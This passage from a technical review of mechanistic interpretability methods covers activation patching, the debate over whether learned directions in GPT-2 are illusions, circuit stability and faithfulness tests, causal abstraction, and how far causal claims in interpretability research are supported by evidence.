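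Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They patched between indirect-object sentences that differ in the order of the first two names, to find where the model stores this order. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed at the last token. A value above 100 percent means that the model favours the wrong name on average.

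| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 14% |

In the MLP, the layer's output weights map the disconnected part to zero. In the residual stream, "disconnected" means only that the Name Movers' queries don't depend on that part, though other components may. The residual stream passes every check, but in the MLP, one direction has a large effect while replacing the whole activation has almost none. Most of that direction's effect depends on its disconnected part, which can't influence the output by itself. This can happen in many ways because at least three quarters of the dimensions among the MLP's hidden neurons are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction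 after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, object to calling this an illusion. They regard such directions as facts about how the network represents information. They point out that the test which removes the disconnected part would also classify h₃ in the toy network as an illusion. The direction of h₃ has a disconnected part too, because h₂ and h₃ can change together in a way that cancels in the output. Without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8.

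That figure comes from using the shortened vector without rescaling it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues expect that rescaling it to unit length, as the original code does, would make the result worse for h₃. But the rescaled vector gives an output of 5, the same as the misleading direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports their conclusion, though not their calculation.

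Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are artificial in the toy case because rotating the hidden values gives the misleading direction the role of h₃. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses it. Someone making a claim about that MLP can't use such a rotation, so the objection is weaker in GPT-2.

The reply also criticises the experiments. The learned direction in the MLP changed the predicted name only 4.2 percent of the time, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that three components with such an effect would be enough to change the prediction. In a test on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may not work for other facts. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the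 indirect-object test, which used new names and templates. Wu, Geiger and colleagues got similar results when they repeated that test. Both groups agree that the name order is in the residual stream after layer 8, and neither thinks that the MLP normally supplies it.

Unnatural states are common in other experiments too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a simple example. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius r, and two prompts produce the activations (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is outside the circle. The paper proves that exhaustive patching of this kind leaves the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates. It also reports larger-than-normal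 departures in three widely used methods, including a version of distributed alignment search.

They don't conclude that these experiments are invalid. A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and harmful if it activates normally inactive pathways or changes behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't measure. Whether it matters depends on the claim. In the toy network, the state (3, 2, 1) is good evidence that an engineer can control the output by setting that direction, but poor evidence that the network normally uses it.

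Grant and colleagues also added a penalty to the search that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the departures without lowering accuracy. But the patch closer to natural states is not always the correct one. Natural states of the toy network have the form (t, 0, t). The correct patch, (1, 0, 5), is about 2.8 from the nearest of them, while the misleading one, (3, 2, 1), is only about 2.4 away. Distance along the dimensions that later layers use is the better measure, and Grant and colleagues tried a version of the penalty that targets those dimensions. It improved results on synthetic tasks, but it requires knowing which dimensions those are.

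### A defect or a contrast?

Li and Janson treat the disagreement between baselines as a defect and describe the learned constant as the unique answer to their question. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* takes the opposite view: "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." On this view, a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model produce a name should use zeros as the baseline, while one who takes it for granted that the model will produce a name, and studies only which one, should use means.

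The philosophy behind patching supports the second view. Mueller traces the method to the test from the rock-throwing example, in which we consider what would have happened without the cause. For Suzy's throw, the meaning of "without" is clear enough, because she keeps hold of the rock. But an attention head always outputs some vector, and no vector, not even zero, amounts to the head's absence. The experimenter therefore has to specify what the head would have output instead.

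The change of sign in the small model also shows that baseline dependence can't be only a defect, because both values of a' are ordinary inputs and every number is exact. Even the learned constant is unique only after someone has chosen the dataset, the loss and the other components to remove.

But some disagreements are errors. An average over seven pABC prompts and an average over a hundred estimate the same quantity, so if they give different faithfulness scores, the error is in the smaller sample. Noise meant to hide a name doesn't measure the intended contrast if it also disrupts the heads that copy names. Swapped names and pABC names define different contrasts, so L5H5 can rank second on one and fall outside the top 26 on the other without either experiment being wrong.

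## From measured effects to claims about a mechanism

Once a researcher has chosen her prompts and baseline, she can compute the effect of patching a head exactly. The claim that a circuit implements a behaviour goes much further, and she reaches it in steps:

1. On this pair of prompts, patching this head changes the output by this amount.
2. Over a population of prompts, it does so on average.
3. A certain set of heads produces the behaviour, and the model can't produce it without them.
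4. Those heads carry out a certain algorithm.
5. No other circuit or algorithm fits the evidence as well.

Forward passes are enough to settle a claim about the effect for a single pair of inputs. A claim about the average effect also depends on the population the pairs are drawn from and is subject to sampling error. Selecting a set of heads as the circuit requires accounting for interactions between heads and choosing a cutoff for including them. To claim that the circuit implements a particular algorithm, we also need a mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables. Claiming that this explanation is unique requires ruling out the alternatives.

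### What the average is over

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat circuit discovery as an estimation problem. For each edge, they want to estimate the average of Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a) over a distribution of prompt pairs, from which a researcher's dataset is a sample. They call this average the natural indirect effect, but it is the total indirect effect with its sign reversed.

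When exact effects were computed for the edges of GPT-2 small on individual prompt pairs, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across pairs was often close to half its mean. Because each effect is exact, this variation reflects the edge mattering more on some prompts than on others, not measurement error. Estimates from edge attribution patching varied more, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean.

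A standard deviation of half the mean is manageable by itself, because averaging over 100 pairs would bring the standard error down to 5 percent of the mean. It becomes a problem when a search uses the averages to decide whether to include each edge, because a small change in the scores can then move every edge near the cutoff in or out of the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues tested how much circuits change by repeating searches from the attribution-patching family on altered data, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

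| Change to the data | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts, with repeats | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New datasets from the same source | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

If the datasets are equally large, a new one should add at least as much sampling noise as a resample, so sampling noise alone can't explain why resampling did worst. The rows also differ in coverage because the researchers didn't paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts.

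The search settings mattered even more. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of seven settings gave circuits with an error of 0.19 or 0.20, yet two of those six overlapped by less than 0.1 with the most typical circuit. Different sets of edges can evidently produce about the same error. The instability of the indirect-object circuits for the same model is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because those circuits don't reproduce the behaviour. Each disagreed with the model on at least 69 percent of prompts.

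Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap across at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They note that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct, since more data or better estimates might reduce it. Their measure counts all edges equally, so it could hide a stable core surrounded by minor edges that vary between resamples.

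### Error bounds on a score

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, puts error bounds on the scores themselves. The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The quantity to estimate is the average score over both distributions. If she fixes the number of tests n in advance, a standard bound puts the true average within

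√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 tests and 95 percent confidence, that is 0.030. But researchers often look at results as they arrive and stop when they like what they see, which invalidates this bound. A version that remains valid however often they look is wider, at 0.070.

A third method gives much narrower bounds when the scores vary little. It tests each possible value of the average using a hypothetical gambler who bets against that value and sets each stake based on past scores. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so the method rules out any value for which this happens. With 2,000 tests on the indirect-object task, the bound was about 0.005.

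Asiaee applied these bounds to circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. The score was the pure indirect effect of restoring the heads' clean outputs, divided by the total effect and clipped to between 0 and 1. The 13-head circuit scored 0.972, and 357 tests were enough to certify that its average score was at least 0.95. Clipping can change the average. If a patch restores 150 percent of the effect on half the prompts and 50 percent on the rest, the average is 1 without clipping and 0.75 with it.

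The choice of interventions can matter far more than the error bound. In another experiment, Asiaee reduced one layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256. The test swapped some of the remaining units' activations between two images and checked whether the full and reduced networks gave the same answer. The same reduced network agreed with the full one 99 percent of the time when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but 69 percent when the chance was 50 percent. Asiaee says that the method solves the problem of estimation, but not the problem of whether an explanation captures the causal structure.

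In the indirect-object results, three Name Movers alone scored 0.964, almost as much as all 13 heads. But the experimenter restored their outputs from a clean run, in which the rest of the model had already computed which name to copy. The high score therefore doesn't show that the three heads can do the task by themselves, even if the bound on the score is tight.

### Sufficiency, necessity, minimality and specificity

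To show that a circuit can do the task, an experiment must make the circuit's heads compute their outputs from what the circuit supplies. This tests sufficiency, one of four properties that a circuit claim may assert.

| Property | Intervention | Result if the circuit has it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Replace everything outside the circuit | The behaviour remains |
| Necessity | Replace the circuit and leave the rest | The behaviour disappears |
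| Minimality | With everything outside replaced, also remove one edge of the circuit at a time | Each removal changes the behaviour |
| Specificity | Replace the circuit and measure other behaviours | The others remain |

Faithfulness scores measure sufficiency and kill scores measure necessity. Sufficiency, necessity and minimality can conflict, and no circuit has all three for the OR gate that ACDC reduced to one head. The one-head and two-head circuits are both sufficient, but only the first is minimal and only the second is necessary.

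Researchers test specificity least often. The net score used to evaluate JuntaLearner subtracts damage to other tasks, but faithfulness and kill scores would be the same for a circuit that serves only one behaviour and for one that the model needs for everything.

### Testing six published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) formulates sufficiency, necessity and minimality as statistical tests. It applies them to two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had already found in trained transformers.

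- **Equivalence** tests strict sufficiency. The circuit should score higher than the full model on 40 to 60 percent of prompts.
- **Independence** tests strict necessity. Once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should no longer depend on the intact model's scores.
- **Minimality** compares each edge of the circuit with edges that probably don't matter. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges and record the change. A real edge should usually matter more.

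| Test | Compiled (both) | Induction | Docstring | Indirect object | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences between the circuit's scores and the model's. A circuit that always scores 0.001 below the model fails, while one that scores 3 points too high on half the prompts and 3 points too low on the others passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often either test would miss one.

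Removing about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, or a fifth of those of the indirect-object circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. For the indirect-object circuit, some of this result may be due to the conflict in the OR gate, since the Backup heads tend to appear unnecessary in a test that removes one edge at a time.

Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, which is an easier standard. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random selection of that size will probably miss at least one important edge. Knocking out any of the four circuits did more damage than knocking out an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model. These comparisons show one kind of specificity, that each circuit matters more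 for its task than other parts of the model do, but they don't show that the circuit matters less for other tasks.

Knocking out the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model when the baseline was matched prompts, but not when it was zeros. This fits the later finding that knocking out all 144 heads of GPT-2 small does less damage than knocking out only the 26 in the indirect-object circuit. The damage from a knockout therefore doesn't measure how much of a mechanism the circuit contains.

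### Linking a network to an algorithm

Even a circuit that passed every test would only show where the behaviour comes from. To say which algorithm the circuit carries out, we need a rule for when a network implements an algorithm. Causal abstraction provides one by treating the network and the algorithm as causal models and requiring them to agree under interventions as well as on ordinary inputs.

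Let L be the network and H the algorithm. A map τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's states, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H abstracts L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i).

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of an algorithm and a network with four binary inputs. The algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if the first two inputs are equal and B₂ to 1 if the last two are equal. It then outputs 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. In the network, two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Their values are equal exactly when the first two inputs are equal, so together they represent B₁.

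The test is the same kind of swap as in the network that adds three numbers. On the input (0, 0, 0, 1), B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so the output is 0. We then set the two hidden units to the values they take on an input that begins (0, 1). This changes B₁ to 0, which matches B₂, and the output changes to 1, as it should. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

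In this example, each of the algorithm's variables has a separate group of units, but the general definition doesn't require that. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions alone doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that several maps can link the same network to the same algorithm.

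### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass standard tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

One study found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. The researchers also started from candidate algorithms, testing only two. They found 159 ways to map these onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

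The same activations can support more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. With a cutoff of 0.3 the neuron is an OR gate, and with a cutoff of 0.7 it is an AND gate. Both descriptions are true, and they conflict only if someone claims that one of them is what the neuron computes. Keeping all three values instead of applying a cutoff would remove the conflict.

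The 85 circuits are also less troubling than they look, because Méloux and colleagues required only that each circuit be sufficient. Testing whether each was also necessary would probably eliminate some. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because each one passed every swap.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and every network had more than one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Nobody can make such a count for a language model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale should explain why.

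### Any algorithm for any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result. Researchers often look for an algorithm's variables in combinations of neurons, so they first transform a layer's activations with a reversible function, the alignment map, and then swap some of the transformed coordinates. Sutter and colleagues show that if this function can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

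- there are at most countably many inputs;
- every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The map can act as a lookup table. Every sentence gives a different activation, so the map can identify the sentence, compute the value of the algorithm's variable and put it in a separate coordinate. Swapping that coordinate may create a combination that no sentence produces. The reverse map can then send this combination to an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. Spare activations always exist because the inputs are countable and the activations are continuous. The map therefore implements the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce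 each answer.

The experiments show that researchers can find such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters against an algorithm for the indirect-object task with one internal variable, the order of the names. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy reached 100 percent on models with random weights, which can't do the task. For the largest model, a flexible map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A linear map approached perfect accuracy only once the model had been trained.

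Flexible maps also undermined a claim about where variables are located. On a task much like the four-input example, linear maps worked less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the variables were no longer there, but the difference vanished with a non-linear map. The maps still have limits in practice, since every map stayed at about 50 percent for one algorithm, which copies the first input and computes the answer from it. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their non-linear map.

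### Restricting the maps

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Activation patching on whole heads already does this, because the experimenter chooses only which heads to replace and doesn't transform their activations. The theorem therefore casts doubt on claims that a learned combination of neurons represents a concept, but not on the measured effect of a head.

For those claims, most researchers use linear maps, to which the theorem does not apply. This choice relies on the hypothesis that networks encode information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly. A failed linear search could then mean either that the variable is absent or that its encoding is non-linear.

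Linear maps can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. The problem resembles the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues found, and it is more likely with more flexible maps.

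Another reply is to judge a map by how well it predicts new cases. Geiger and colleagues recommend studying these questions in connection with generalisation and prediction. Philosophers faced the same problem when they asked what makes a physical system a computer, because sufficiently loose mappings seemed to let almost anything implement any program. Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem guarantees nothing about unseen inputs. But they measured accuracy on held-out examples, and the random networks still passed, so new examples of the same kind are not a hard enough test. Comparing each result with the same map trained on a random network is a useful safeguard. On the indirect-object task, this comparison would have immediately shown that the flexible maps also fit random networks.

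### Can several explanations be valid?

One could also accept several explanations. Pluralist philosophers of science argue that explanations can coexist when they serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. Méloux and colleagues deliberately excluded that case by fixing the purpose and the kind of simplification. Even so, they note that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

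On a pragmatic view, an explanation only needs to predict and control behaviour. I find this convincing only when explanations agree on the effects of anything a user might do to the network, and perfect faithfulness does not guarantee that. Two circuits can both reproduce XOR even though removing one stops the network from computing it and removing the other does not. Someone who wants to switch off the behaviour needs to know which one to remove.

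### Matching claims to evidence

Two position papers from 2026 ask researchers to state more carefully what supports their causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers chosen to cover four research areas. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part, and four didn't mention them. Five used a validation score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumes. Three did so in part, and the other two were mainly critiques of existing methods.

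A second audit, with two coders, covered 30 papers. Again none had a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 substituted a validation score, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues, so they couldn't have found a section in the main text. They also agreed only weakly about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu say that neither sample shows how common the problem is in the field.

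They want researchers to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it, list the assumptions, test or stress-test them, and explain what changes if the assumptions fail. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the circuit includes all the relevant pathways, patching doesn't activate dormant ones, and the output measure captures the behaviour of interest.

The effect of a patch doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. If a patch activates a dormant pathway, Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) is still exactly the total indirect effect, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model normally works this way. Researchers can intervene to test whether the circuit includes every relevant pathway, so they needn't assume that it does. The demand for disclosure is therefore reasonable for claims about mechanisms, but not for the effects themselves.

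Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims using Pearl's ladder of causal evidence. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the three rungs are:

- **Association:** do certain activations predict refusal?
- **Intervention:** does changing them alter how often the model refuses?
- **Counterfactual:** on a particular prompt where the model complied, would changing them have made it refuse?

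A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The study assigned many claims to a rung by their verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", and acknowledges that authors may use these words more loosely.

They place activation patching on the intervention rung and describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Necessity is one of their examples, because a set of components was necessary on a particular prompt only if the output would have been different without it. But in a network, unlike in medicine, a researcher can run the same prompt again with specified replacement values for those components and compare the outputs.

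Their other warnings hold up better. An effect measured exactly on one prompt may not hold for new prompts, and finding a circuit that works doesn't show that it's the only one. Decoding a concept from an activation doesn't show that the model uses it. More forward passes on the same prompts won't resolve these problems, because they concern the wider population of prompts, rival explanations and the meaning assigned to an activation.

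*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* offers a checklist closer to these needs. Researchers using it declare which theories they are considering before they use the outputs to choose between them, record the internal states their patches reach, and match the range of interventions before comparing experiments. The last item came from experience with 185 runs. In 105 of them, patching two sites together seemed to constrain some theory less than patching them separately, but that number fell to 9 when both experiments used the same range of replacement values.
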